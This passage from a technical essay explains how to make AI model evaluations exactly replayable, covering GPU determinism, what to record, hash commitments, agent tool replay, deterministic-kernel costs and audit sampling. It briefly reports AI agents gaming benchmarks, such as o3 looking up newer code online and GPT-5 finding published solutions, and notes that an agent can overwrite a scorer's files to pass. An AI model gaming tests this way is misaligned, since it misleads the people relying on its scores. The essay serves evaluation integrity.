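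Averaging over seeds also makes the result more useful, because a single run can be lucky even if nobody chose its seed. But it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, identifies the choice of questions as the larger source of error and warns against using the spread between seeds as a margin of error when comparing models.

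## What must be recorded for an exact replay?

A verifier with the right seed still has to recreate the conditions that produced the logits. Cankaya looked for those conditions by testing two unmodified inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, on several types of rented Nvidia GPU, mostly with prompts of about 10,000 tokens.

He compared repeated runs by their log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to tokens. In Transformers he also compared keys and hidden states (the rows of numbers that represent each token between layers). For decode, he gave both runs the same tokens to process, so that one different token choice couldn't change all the later numbers.

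To get bitwise identical results, he kept the GPU type, the number of GPUs sharing each layer, the weight format, the software and the batch size the same. The software had to match down to the attention backend and the kernels that unpack compressed weights. Switching to another card of the same type made no difference, so a verifier doesn't need the evaluator's own machine.

The table shows what happened when one condition changed. It combines the paper's results with those in Cankaya's earlier post, *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature*.

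| Change | Effect on the numbers |
|---|---|
| Another card of the same type | None |
| Whole layers spread over one, two or four GPUs | None |
| CUDA (Nvidia's GPU software) 12.8 to 12.9, on an A100 | None |
| CUDA 11.8 to 12.1, on an A100 | Hidden states differ by 1 to 5% |
| Different attention backend | Differ |
| Different compression method with the same number of bits | Differ |
| Different number of GPUs sharing each layer | Differ |
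| Different batch size in decode | Usually differ |
| Different batch size in prefill | Differ for short texts, but not above about 4,000 tokens |

The update to CUDA 12.9 was harmless because it brought no new kernels for the A100. It might not be on another GPU, so the record needs the exact CUDA version. The last row matters for evaluations because the earlier post lists batch size in prefill as having no effect, but the later paper limits this to long texts, and most multiple-choice questions are much shorter than 4,000 tokens.

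The exceptions were the models with integer weights whose kernels use atomic additions. For Qwen3-8B in GPTQ format, vLLM fell back on such a kernel when Cankaya switched off the Marlin kernel. Kimi-K2-Thinking also varied, which he traced to the unpacking of its 4-bit weights. No record can make such a run repeatable, so the evaluator has to rule out these kernels before the test.

### Five items and a problem with batch size

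Cankaya concludes that a verifier can reproduce a run on Nvidia GPUs, provided it used no atomic additions, from five items:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the format that the server used
- the division of work among GPUs, separately for prefill and decode
- the software versions and any custom kernels
- the batch size at each pass through the model

Only the batch size changes while the server runs. Cankaya counts it as one extra integer per pass, which takes almost no storage. But if a pass mixes prefill and decode, the record also needs each request's phase and length. An 18,000-token answer in a batch of 64 would then need more than a million entries.

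Even that may not be enough for every kernel. In one kernel that Bao and colleagues examined, the order of addition depends on the length of the other requests in the batch. In a mixture-of-experts model, the text of those requests determines how many tokens reach each expert. Cankaya never saw the text of other requests affect a result, but he mentions recording whole batches as a safer option. This is easy for an evaluator who reserves its GPUs for the test, because all the requests in a batch are questions from the same benchmark and are logged anyway.

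A dishonest evaluator could also exploit changes in batch size. Yuan and colleagues found that batch size alone could move a small model's AIME'24 score by several points. Even with a fixed seed, an evaluator could therefore run the test under many different loads and report the result it preferred.

With batch-invariant kernels, the verifier can use whatever batch size suits its machine, and the evaluator gains nothing by trying different ones. The batch size must still be recorded if the kernels fail on the model in question, as vLLM's and SGLang's did on Gemma 3.

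Cankaya notes that if outputs don't depend on batch size, nobody can use them to tell whether a server was processing extra requests that its owner didn't report. A treaty that limits computation might therefore require kernels that are not batch invariant. Hidden requests matter much less in a dispute about a score.

### From the logits to the score

Cankaya's list covers the logits but not sampling. To reproduce the rest of the evaluation run, a verifier needs the question, the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the question), the sampling settings, the seeds, the token limit and the code that scores the answer. The record must include the output as tokens as well as text, because different tokens can spell the same text. A model might write "evaluation" as one token or as "eval" and "uation", and the logits that follow would differ.

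Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, already saves much of this. According to *inspect_ai.log*, its log format has fields for the generation settings, package versions, time and token limits, and every message and score. It also records the version of the test's source code, whether that code had uncommitted changes, and any settings changed during the run.

Inspect's log format has no dedicated fields for the GPU type, the batch sizes or a hash of the weights, but an evaluator could add them to the free-form metadata. If the model runs on a separate server, the evaluator would also have to record that server's software, since the package list may cover only the machine running Inspect. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that, by default, Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses only for errors and the first few calls to each model. Anyone planning a replay should therefore turn on full logging.

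The record should also include the agent program and its instructions. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing this program's configuration could shift pass rates by up to 20%. Two studies can therefore get quite different scores on the same tasks without either being wrong.

CAISI's published account of its V4 Pro test doesn't give the serving software, the number of GPUs, the seeds or which questions ran on which type of GPU. CAISI may well have this information in its own files. Without it, DeepSeek could run a similar test but not an exact replay.

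*An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer example. Each reported run has a "freeze record" that identifies the task, model, prompt template, environment, scorer and seed policy by version or hash. For each action, the suite also stores hashes of the prompt, the raw output and the command the software read from it. The suite doesn't aim for bitwise identical logits, so an exact replay would need Cankaya's items as well.

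### Why the hashes must come before the dispute

An evaluator who keeps the only copy of the record can change it. Inspect keeps a history when a user edits a score with its score-editing function. But a user can also load a log, alter it and save it, so a log without an edit history may still have been altered.

A more sophisticated way to cheat would be to replace the whole record. Suppose an evaluator reports a false score of 70% and the developer objects. The evaluator could then repeat the test privately until an honest run gives 70%, and hand over its record. Every entry would be true and the replay would match, but the record would not come from the run behind the original report.

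If the evaluator hands over a cryptographic hash of its record when the run ends, it can't later present a different record as the original. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

The parties need two deposits. The first, made before the run, is the commitment that precedes the choice of seed, extended to the answer key and the scoring code. The second, made after the run, covers the outputs and has to arrive before the evaluator learns which answers the verifier will check. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) addresses the similar risk that a company gives its users a cheaper model but answers an inspector's questions with the promised one. The proposed system binds the company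 to the model's internal values before the inspector's query arrives.

The developer should deposit the hash of the weights. This stops the evaluator from testing other weights and the developer from claiming later that the evaluator tested an outdated version. The benchmark's owner deposits the questions and answers, and the evaluator deposits the rest.

The depositor also needs someone to confirm the date. A system described in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) gets a signed timestamp from a trusted authority. Rival states might not agree on an authority, but they can send each other the hashes and sign receipts, so that each holds a receipt signed by the other. They can also publish the hashes if they want to convince third countries. Some of this is entering normal practice. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting evaluations,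 includes an item on whether the evaluator used commitments such as hashes of an unpublished plan.

A hash hides its input only if nobody can guess the input. Anyone could hash the letters A to D and see which result matches the hash of a one-letter answer. The depositor therefore attaches a long random number to each answer before hashing the two together, and reveals the number only when revealing the answer.

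To avoid revealing the whole benchmark, the evaluator can use a Merkle tree. It hashes the record of each question, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. It deposits only that hash. To prove that the deposited hash covers a particular record out of 198, the evaluator reveals that record and eight other hashes, which are enough to recompute the deposited hash.

### Hashing values from inside the model

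Logits allow a stricter check than tokens, but with 100,000 possible tokens and two bytes per logit, recording them for a 10,000-token answer takes 2 gigabytes. Recording a 32-byte hash of the logits at each position instead would take 320 kilobytes.

Cankaya proposes hashing even less, for example only the hidden state at the last layer and last token of a long text. Because that state depends on all the earlier tokens, a rounding difference almost anywhere in the computation is likely to change the hash. One hash is enough to tell whether two runs match, but not where they diverged. To find where, the evaluator has to hash values at regular intervals, such as every thousand tokens.

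Other systems commit to more data. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system that puts 192 intermediate results from Llama-2-7B, about 50 million numbers in total, into a Merkle tree. *IMMACULATE* (2026) has the server log the logits at each choice of a token or an expert, and estimates that this requires about one kilobyte per token even for the largest open models.

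Hashes show that a record hasn't changed, but they don't make a run repeatable. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that ten separate set-ups of the same model gave identical fingerprints for the weights, but four of 20 repeat runs on the same input produced different tokens.

### When the model uses tools

An agent's text comes from two sources. The model writes a command, a program carries it out, and the model reads the output before its next turn. If C_k is the text before turn k, G_k the model's reply and R_k the tool's output, then

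C_(k+1) = C_k + G_k + R_k,

where + joins texts end to end.

A verifier can replay only the model's part. It takes each C_k from the record, checks that the model produces G_k, and then adds the recorded R_k. It runs no commands, so changes in the outside world can't affect the check. If the engine rounds differently when it reuses cached values, the verifier must still reproduce how the server handled earlier turns.

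The alternative is to restart the environment and run the model's commands again. This checks the tools too, but a single difference in R_k changes the text the model reads and may change all its later replies. Bjarnason and colleagues recorded 1.88 million tool calls in 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench Verified, or about 31 per attempt. If each call independently had a 99% chance of returning exactly the same text, an attempt with 31 calls would have only about a 73% chance (0.99³¹) of finishing without a difference.

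Internet access makes such differences likely. In late 2025 CAISI searched its old logs for cheating and found that OpenAI's o3 had solved two SWE-Bench Verified tasks by looking up newer versions of the code online. In three other cases, GPT-5 had found published solutions to hacking challenges. The same commands would fail today if those pages were gone. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install software. None of the benchmarks in the survey of vulnerability patching blocks internet access at the network level.

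The clock is another source of differences. A command that lists files may print when each file was last changed. Scoring code can also depend on the time. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) mentions random seeds taken from the clock, along with network calls and races between parallel tests.

Software packages also change after a benchmark's release. The Harbor researchers found that official solutions in several benchmarks no longer passed the benchmarks' own tests, usually for this reason. Even on the same day, a new copy of an environment may behave differently from the original. *BenchMeUp* (2026) describes an agent that builds benchmark tasks inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software. In 108 of 198 tasks, a step that had worked in the agent's container failed in a fresh one, most often because it relied on something the agent had installed or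 left behind. Saving a snapshot of the container avoids most of these problems, but not those caused by the network or the clock.

The effects of time limits are harder to reproduce because they depend on hardware speed. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), removing the time and memory limits of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, raised scores by 5 to 10 points. Delays and repeated requests at the model server had used up time that the agent needed for the task. A verifier with slower deterministic kernels could therefore hit timeouts that the evaluator did not.

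Zhong and colleagues found that such conditions can reverse a comparison. They tested variants of a control program for web agents in a clean replay and then on a live system under moderate stress. In all 12 comparisons, the variant that did better in the clean replay did worse under stress.

Evaluators can make results depend less on timing by setting long time limits or by limiting tokens instead. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench gives every task eight hours, and leading models now rarely or never run out of time. CAISI set its budgets for V4 Pro in tokens, which a verifier can count exactly on any machine. Individual commands may still time out.

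### What recorded tool outputs leave unchecked

Replaying the model against recorded tool outputs can't show whether the tools actually produced those outputs. An evaluator could replace the message "all tests passed" with an error before it reaches the model. The model might then undo a correct repair, and an exact replay would reproduce that mistake.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) illustrates the gap with an experiment using debugging software that records each call an agent makes to a model or a tool. Developers can later run any of these calls again and take the rest from the record. Chawla and Koul made 192 altered versions of some tools and tried to detect the changes by replaying recordings. Replays that took every tool output from the record detected none. Replays that ran the tools detected 51, including every version that allowed the unsafe action in the original recording.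 The test covered only six invented incidents and used a scripted stand-in for the model.

Their method suggests a way to check the tools separately. The verifier reruns the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment, without the model, and compares the new outputs with the recorded ones. Because the model isn't running, a different timestamp can't change what it does next, and a person can judge whether the difference matters. This check and a replay of the model together cover most of an attempt, but not outputs that came from the internet or depended on timing.

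Both checks need a complete record. Chronicle doesn't capture tool calls that run in parallel, and it misses any call that the developer forgot to mark. An evaluator can reduce the risk of missing calls by sending all traffic between the model and its tools through one program that logs it.

The record should also include the final state of the container, so that the verifier can score the result again. The verifier must do this in a clean copy. The Harbor researchers warn that an agent sharing a container with the scorer can overwrite the scorer's files and give itself a pass.

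### AI graders and AI evaluators

When a model grades written answers, a verifier can replay the grader on the recorded answers without running the tested model. The grader needs its own full record, from the weights to the output tokens, which must also include the program that extracts the verdict from the grader's reply. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports a pilot study in which such a program failed on about 24% of the free-form replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

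Many evaluators use closed models as graders, which outsiders can't replay. Ayyagari had four closed models judge the same answers ten times at temperature 0. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the grader and the benchmark. With the main grader, the flips mostly averaged out and the top of the ranking stayed the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9% for two of OpenAI's smaller models.

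A closed grader may also become unavailable. Ayyagari planned to include an older version of Gemini Pro, but the cloud platform withdrew it during the study. An open grader with deposited weights is safer for a result that a rival may dispute years later.

An exact replay of the grader doesn't show that another grader would agree. Ayyagari expected one model to beat the other in each of 15 pairs. Twelve of these expectations held in every run with the main grader, but only eight held with every grader that judged the pair.

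A verifier can't replay human decisions, so the best substitute is a note of who changed which result and why. Inspect's log has fields for this. For example, when CAISI searched its logs for cheating, an AI tool flagged suspicious passages and people confirmed the cases of successful cheating. A verifier can replay the tool's flagging, but the people's confirmations have to be documented.

An AI evaluator, such as the "evaluations bot" that Scher and Thiergart suggest, chooses the tests itself. It is an agent whose main tool is the model under test, so each model's replies are part of the other's input. If both run deterministically, the verifier can replay each one, using the other's recorded replies as input. Together, the two replays check the whole conversation, because the evaluator's tool outputs are the tested model's replies.

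The verifier has to compare every message, not only the bot's final report, because an agent's runs can reach the same decision through different tool calls (*Replayable Financial Agents*, 2026). The record also has to include tests that the bot started and then dropped, since a bot can skew the result by reporting only some of its tests, even if none of its outputs is false.

### A specimen record for one question

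The table gives an invented example of what an evaluator might deposit for one multiple-choice question answered without tools. The evaluator hashes the entries and keeps the full versions for the verifier.

| Item | Entry | Deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the developer's FP8 files | Before the run |
| Question and answer key | Question 57, hashed with a random number | Before |
| Prompt | System prompt and template, as exact text | Before |
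| GPUs | Eight H200s, sharing every layer in both prefill and decode | Before |
| Software | Snapshot of the server's container, GPU driver version, attention backend | Before |
| Server settings | Batch-invariant kernels on, prefix caching and speculative decoding off | Before |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, no top-k or top-p filter, Gumbel-Max, limit of 60,000 tokens | Before |
| Seed formula | Hash of the run's seed, the question number and the attempt number | Before |
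| Scoring code | Exact version, with no unsaved changes | Before |
| Run's seed | Random number from both parties, drawn after the first deposit | After the run |
| Input and output | 412 input tokens and 18,250 output tokens, as token numbers | After |
| Batch sizes | Not needed with these kernels | None |
| Internal values | 19 hashes of the last layer's hidden state, at every thousandth output token and the last one | After |
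| Interruptions | No crashes, restarts or repeated requests | After |
| Result | Answer C, marked right | After |

At four bytes per token, the input and output take about 75 kilobytes, and the 19 hashes add 608 bytes. For a question with tools, the evaluator would also save a snapshot of the environment before the run. After the run, the evaluator would add every command, its complete output and how long it took, along with the container's final state.

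## What do deterministic execution and replay cost?

Making a run repeatable may slow it down for the evaluator, and the verifier has to redo some or all of the computation to replay it.

An evaluator who uses ordinary kernels and records the batch sizes, as Cankaya proposes, loses no speed, but the verifier has to rebuild the same batches. Batch-invariant kernels spare the verifier this work but slow down the original run.

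### How much slower is the original run?

The developers of the first deterministic modes published timings for them, and later papers timed the same modes again to compare them with faster alternatives. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) tested vLLM's mode on models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues tested it on much larger models, and *LLM-42* timed SGLang's mode. All three groups were measuring a competitor to their own system.

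Some of these sources report running time, and others report throughput, the number of tokens processed per second. The table converts the figures to running time relative to a normal run, so 1.5 means the deterministic run took one and a half times as long.

| Deterministic mode | Measured by | Model and hardware | Workload | Running time (normal mode = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch-invariant kernels, on vLLM | Thinking Machines | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 1,000 answers of 90 to 110 tokens | 2.1 (55 seconds against 26) |
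| The same, with a better attention kernel | Thinking Machines | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | The same | 1.6 (42 seconds against 26) |
| SGLang | LMSYS | Qwen3-8B, one H200 | 256 requests, with 1,024 to 8,192 tokens each of input and output | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| SGLang | *LLM-42* | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 | 4,096 requests, all available at the start | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| vLLM | Qi and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | Four requests at a time, 64 output tokens each | 2.2 to 2.5 |
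| vLLM | Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Tencent's Hy3 | 300 requests per workload | Up to 3.8 |
| DeepSeek's own kernels | *DeepSeek-V4* | DeepSeek V4 | None given | "Minimal" overhead, no figure |
| Vosti | Qin and colleagues | Models including Gemma4-31B, one H200 | Four simulated agent sessions of six turns | Above 1, but 1.1 to 2.2 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode |

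The differences between rows don't show which mode is best. LMSYS compared its average slowdown of 34% with the 61.5% implied by Thinking Machines' 42 seconds. But the answers in the LMSYS test were at least ten times as long as Thinking Machines' answers of about 100 tokens, and the two tests used different normal modes as baselines. Speed also depends on settings unrelated to rounding. CUDA graphs alone made SGLang's deterministic mode about 2.8 times as fast, by letting the server record a sequence of kernels and launch it with a single command.

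Measurements of the slowdown can differ widely even for a single kernel. Thinking Machines found its batch-invariant matrix multiplication about 20% slower than Nvidia's cuBLAS library. On an H100, with a matrix shape from Llama-3.1-8B, *LLM-42* measured at most 194 trillion operations per second for the same kernel and 527 trillion for cuBLAS, a loss of 63%. The 20% figure applies only to matrix multiplication, although Cankaya cites it as the loss of throughput from batch-invariant kernels in general. Thinking Machines' complete runs took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long with batch-invariant kernels.

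The slowdown can be worse on a shared server. In one test by the Microsoft and University of Washington researchers who built LLM-42, only one request in a batch of 11 needed determinism, but SGLang had to send all 11 through the slower kernels. Throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. At 18 new requests per second, the deterministic mode raised the median response time from 2.8 to 10.6 seconds. An evaluator with its own GPUs and a fixed list of questions cares only about the total running time.

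Vosti's speed relative to other systems depends on the balance between prefill and decode. Its matrix multiplication uses small tiles, which suit decode, and it generated tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Its prefill was slower than vLLM's and SGLang's. The test favored Vosti because the simulated agents spent over 90% of their time in decode. A benchmark with long documents and one-word answers would not favor it.

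### The largest models

Zhao and colleagues' measurements are the most relevant to a model like V4 Pro because two of the three models they tested are mixture-of-experts models with hundreds of billions of parameters. vLLM's batch-invariant mode increased the time for one decode step with 32 requests from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. On a production-like workload with Qwen3-235B, decoding finished after 124 seconds instead of 37.

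Most of the extra time went into matrix multiplication. In one pass through Qwen3-235B, each of four groups of matrix multiplications took 9 to 19 milliseconds longer, and attention took 14 milliseconds longer. RMSNorm added only 0.2 milliseconds. The slowdown was greatest for multiplications that produce few outputs, each from a long sum, where a fast kernel would use split-K. In the worst case, the batch-invariant kernel took 36 times as long.

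DeepSeek wrote its own kernels for these operations. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead of batch-invariant decoding attention as negligible, but says that giving up split-K may slow down some matrix multiplications. If this is right, a large model can run deterministically at close to normal speed, and vLLM's slowdown comes mainly from kernels that need more tuning. But DeepSeek gives no measurements, and an evaluator without its kernels should plan for the higher figures, at which a run that normally takes 10 hours could take 38.

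### Generating fast and checking afterwards

LLM-42, released in January 2026, uses ordinary kernels for most of the computation and repairs the few tokens that rounding changes. Its developers ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then on a busy server. For most requests, the two answers agreed for hundreds of tokens, but hardly any tokens matched after the first difference.

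The system therefore generates a short stretch of text with the fast kernels and then checks it in a second pass that always has the same shape. Suppose the stretch, or window, is four tokens long:

1. Prefill produces the first token. LLM-42 doesn't mix prompts from different requests, so this token is already repeatable.
2. The fast kernels propose three more tokens.
3. The checking pass takes all four tokens as input and computes which token should follow each of them.
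4. If its first three results match the proposals, the server keeps them and also gains a fourth new token from the last position.
5. If the second proposal is wrong, the server keeps the first, replaces the second with the token from the checking pass and discards the third. Generation resumes from there.

Each check yields at least one new token, so the server can't get stuck. The server overwrites the keys and values from the fast kernels with those from the checking pass. Otherwise, small rounding differences would remain in the KV cache and could change later tokens. If an answer ends partway through a window, dummy tokens fill the rest.

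In LLM-42, checking took up to 0.75 milliseconds per token with small windows and 0.05 with a window of 512 tokens. But larger windows waste more work, because one mismatch makes the server discard the rest of the window. The server regenerated about 7% of tokens with 32-token windows, compared with 46% with 256-token windows. LLM-42 therefore checks small windows from several requests together, for example 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

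In offline tests where every request needed determinism, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. It regenerated at most 11% of tokens. When one of 11 requests needed determinism, throughput stayed within about 3% of normal.

Zhao and colleagues got much worse results for LLM-42. It was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode when all requests needed determinism. The server rejected 18% of the fast kernels' tokens with Qwen3-8B, 24% with Qwen3-32B and 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model similar in total size to Qwen3-32B. Zhao and colleagues suggest changes in expert routing as a possible cause. LLM-42's own speed tests covered only one dense 8-billion-parameter model, so its good results may not carry over to the models that governments want to test.

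### Padding every batch

CoRun, from August 2026, processes prompts one at a time and pads every decode batch with dummy entries, to a total of 256 in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Its throughput was 15 to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode, and its combined throughput across the workloads was more than twice as high for each of the three large models. The decode step that took 88.4 milliseconds in the batch-invariant mode took 32.6 milliseconds with CoRun.

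CoRun is still usually slower than a normal server. Processing prompts one at a time causes the largest slowdown, and on one workload CoRun produced no output for the first 30 seconds while it worked through them. Turning off split-KV in decode slowed it by another 15 to 41% when prompts varied in length, but only 1 to 9% when their lengths were similar. In one DeepSeek-V3 test, CoRun was faster than vLLM's normal mode because keeping prefill and decode separate let it use CUDA graphs for attention.

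CoRun works best when most of the 256 places hold real requests. With only one active request, it was slower than the batch-invariant mode when the batch had more than 64 places. An evaluation suits CoRun at first, since all the questions are available at once and every answer needs determinism. But a few reasoning answers may run much longer than the rest, and the server would finish them in batches made up mostly of dummy requests. An evaluator could reduce this waste by running several benchmarks together.

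Zhao and colleagues tested CoRun's determinism by running 32 prompts per model both alone and in a batch of 32. The outputs all matched, but each was at most eight tokens long. Such a short test could easily miss a rare mismatch, so the main support for CoRun's determinism is the argument that its kernels process every position in the batch the same way.

### Fixing the shape of each request

BlockLock, from November 2026, keeps the efficiency of processing several prompts together. It sorts prompts into fixed length classes and always puts the same number of requests in a batch. Ordinary batching often pads every prompt to the length of the longest one, so a request's position and the shape of its computation depend on the other prompts in the batch.

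It has two modes. In Rows, each prompt gets a row as wide as its class. If the class is 192 tokens wide, a 180-token prompt gets 12 tokens of padding, regardless of the other prompts. All the requests then decode together, so Rows suits a full benchmark. In Pack, the server joins the prompts into one long sequence, always puts the protected request at the end, and adds dummy tokens to make up any difference in the other prompts' lengths. Only the protected request then decodes, so Pack suits a verifier who wants to replay one answer.

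With four requests per batch and 64 output tokens per request, Rows took 5 to 7% longer than normal vLLM, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode took more than twice as long. When the neighbouring requests changed, only 53% of pairs of repeated runs gave the same text with ordinary padded batching, compared with all pairs with either BlockLock mode.

Rows adds more overhead when prompts are much shorter than their class. For one group of code-editing requests, it took 44% longer than ordinary padded batching in PyTorch. Qi and colleagues tested only dense models of up to 14 billion parameters with greedy decoding. They report that a version of CoRun took more than three times as long as Rows, but they ran it with only four of 256 places filled, a situation CoRun isn't meant for.

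Ordinary kernels also need checking before use. On an H100, the default attention kernels from Nvidia's cuDNN library gave different logits in repeated runs of the same request, and in one case this changed the text after 280 tokens. Qi and colleagues had to turn those kernels off.

### Checking a finished answer in one pass

A verifier who has the recorded answer can check it in a single prefill pass, because the model can process all the answer's tokens in parallel. The verifier then applies the sampler with the recorded seed at each position and checks that it picks the recorded token.

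The time saved comes mostly from reading memory less often. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and stores each in one byte. The hardware must read 100 gigabytes of weights to generate one token for one request. At 5 terabytes per second, this takes 20 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes well under one millisecond. An answer of 30,000 tokens would take ten minutes. Servers share each read of the weights among the requests in a batch, and a parallel pass shares it among thousands of positions in the same answer. *LLM-42* puts the efficiency gain at one to two orders of magnitude.

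In LMSYS's longest test of Qwen3-8B with the FlashAttention 3 backend, SGLang's deterministic mode generated about 1,070 tokens per second on one H200. By a rough estimate, generating 198 answers of 30,000 tokens each would take about an hour and a half at that rate. Processing the same tokens in parallel takes about 2 × 10^17 operations, including attention, or roughly ten minutes at a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

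The parallel pass is an exact check only if prefill and decode produce the same bits, which several current deterministic modes do not guarantee. If the bits can differ, the verifier must replay the answer token by token, which takes about as much compute as the original run.

Methods that speed up the original run can therefore make the replay slower. CoRun allows split sums in attention during prefill but not during decode, and its other kernels also run on different shapes in the two phases, so an ordinary parallel pass over a finished CoRun answer would probably not match the original run. BlockLock doesn't guarantee that the phases agree either. An evaluator who accepts slower kernels that treat both phases alike, such as Vosti's, makes the verifier's check faster.

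LLM-42 also uses different orders of addition in prefill and decode, but its final tokens all come from prefill or from the fixed-shape checking passes. A verifier could in principle repeat only those passes on the recorded text and skip the fast generation.

### An estimate for GPQA-Diamond

Cankaya estimates the cost of a pass through a model as

operations ≈ 2 × N × T,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and T is the number of tokens. The 2 is there because the model does one multiplication and one addition with each parameter. For a mixture-of-experts model, N is much smaller than the total size.

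Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters answers the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond with 30,000 tokens each. The replay then takes

2 × (100 × 10^9) × (198 × 30,000) ≈ 1.2 × 10^18 operations.

A modern data-centre GPU can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second at peak. At 40% of that rate, one run would take about 50 minutes. With a batch-invariant kernel that reaches only 194 trillion per second, as in the LLM-42 test, it would take about 1.7 hours. Ten runs with different seeds would take ten times as long.

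The formula leaves out the computation attention uses to compare tokens with each other, which grows with the length of the text. Cankaya estimates that this equals the rest of the computation when the number of tokens in the context is about three times the length of the row of numbers that represents each token. For rows of 7,000 numbers, that is 21,000 tokens. A token in a 30,000-token answer has 15,000 tokens before it on average, so the comparisons would add about 70% to the computation the formula counts. Newer models that compare each token with only part of the text would need less.

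The estimate is also for a model that fits on one GPU. A large mixture-of-experts model needs enough memory for all its experts, including those a given token doesn't use, so the verifier may need eight or more GPUs for a few minutes each. The verifier also has to load the weights and move data between GPUs, and may need the same number of GPUs as the evaluator to match the evaluator's results bit for bit. For a small benchmark, setting up the right software and hardware could easily take longer than the replay.

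Replaying agent tests takes more compute. If each of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified produced a text of 100,000 tokens, including the tools' outputs, a replay would need 10^19 operations, or about 7 hours on the same GPU. Including the attention computation would raise the total to about a day. These estimates assume that the verifier uses the recorded tool outputs and keeps the KV cache between turns, so that it processes each token only once.

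### Replaying part of a test

A verifier can save work by replaying a random sample. Suppose that a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier replays k of them. Each sampled record is honest with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them are honest is (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The size of the collection doesn't matter if it is much larger than the sample. Cankaya, who has in mind a treaty inspector monitoring a whole data centre, uses a sample of 50 batches of 64 requests as an example. At an average of 6,000 tokens per request and 100 billion active parameters, replaying these 3,200 requests takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations, or less than three hours on the GPU in the estimate above. This would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in 1,000. Having the same chance of catching one who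 falsifies one in 10,000 would take ten times as much work.

OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many model providers, handles about two trillion tokens a day. Replaying the smaller sample of 3,200 requests would take about one hundred-thousandth of the computation needed to serve one day of that traffic.

The 96% figure applies only if each request is a separate random draw. If the operator falsified entire batches, one in every 1,000, then choosing 50 batches would amount to only 50 draws, and the chance of catching a false one would be about 5%. The verifier can avoid this by drawing requests individually. With ordinary kernels, it then has to rebuild a full batch around each request, which could multiply the work by up to 64. Batch-invariant kernels make this rebuilding unnecessary.

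A benchmark needs a much larger sample in proportion to its size. Changing 4 of the 198 answers on GPQA-Diamond moves the score by two points, enough to reverse the order of the three closely matched models in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment. The simple formula is also slightly wrong here, because each replayed answer leaves fewer unchecked ones. If the verifier replays 99 answers chosen at random, the chance of missing all four altered ones is

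(99/198) × (98/197) × (97/196) × (96/195) ≈ 0.06,

so it finds at least one with a probability of about 94%. The simple formula would give 87%.

| Answers replayed, of 198 | Chance of finding 1 altered answer | At least one of 4 | At least one of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 35% | 73% |
| 50 | 25% | 69% | 97% |
| 99 | 50% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 150 | 76% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

A sample of 20 would catch crude tampering but would usually miss the few changes that matter in a close comparison. Since the whole replay takes only a GPU-hour or two, a verifier with the right hardware has little reason to check only half of a test this small. Sampling makes more sense for long agent tests, or when the verifier has to generate the answers token by token.

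The verifier can also choose which answers to replay based on the accusation. If a developer suspects that the evaluator changed right answers into wrong ones, the altered answers must be among those marked wrong. V4 Pro scored 90%, so about 20 answers were marked wrong. Replaying all 20 would find any such change for about a tenth of the cost of a full replay.

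## Can the replay run on different hardware?

The cost estimates so far assume that the verifier has the same type of GPU as the evaluator, but rival states may not. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese companies make their own, such as Huawei's Ascend series. CAISI tested V4 Pro on H200 and B200 GPUs, so a Chinese verifier without them couldn't simply repeat the run. An American verifier would have the same problem with a test that a Chinese evaluator ran on Ascend chips. Even a verifier who can buy any chip may have trouble finding the original type if a dispute starts years later, after data centres have replaced their GPUs.

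Installing the same software on another type of chip isn't enough to make the replay exact, because a kernel controls the order in which a GPU combines its subtotals but can't change the circuits that compute them.

### How chips differ in their arithmetic

A tensor core multiplies several pairs of numbers and adds all the products to a running total in one step. It lines the products up with the largest one, cuts off digits beyond a fixed width, adds what is left and then shortens the total, whereas IEEE 754, the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, would require it to round after every addition. Chip makers have a reason to keep the fixed width small, because the silicon area and power a multiplier needs depend strongly on the precision of its additions, according to PyTorch's *some matrix multiplication engines are not as accurate as we thought*.

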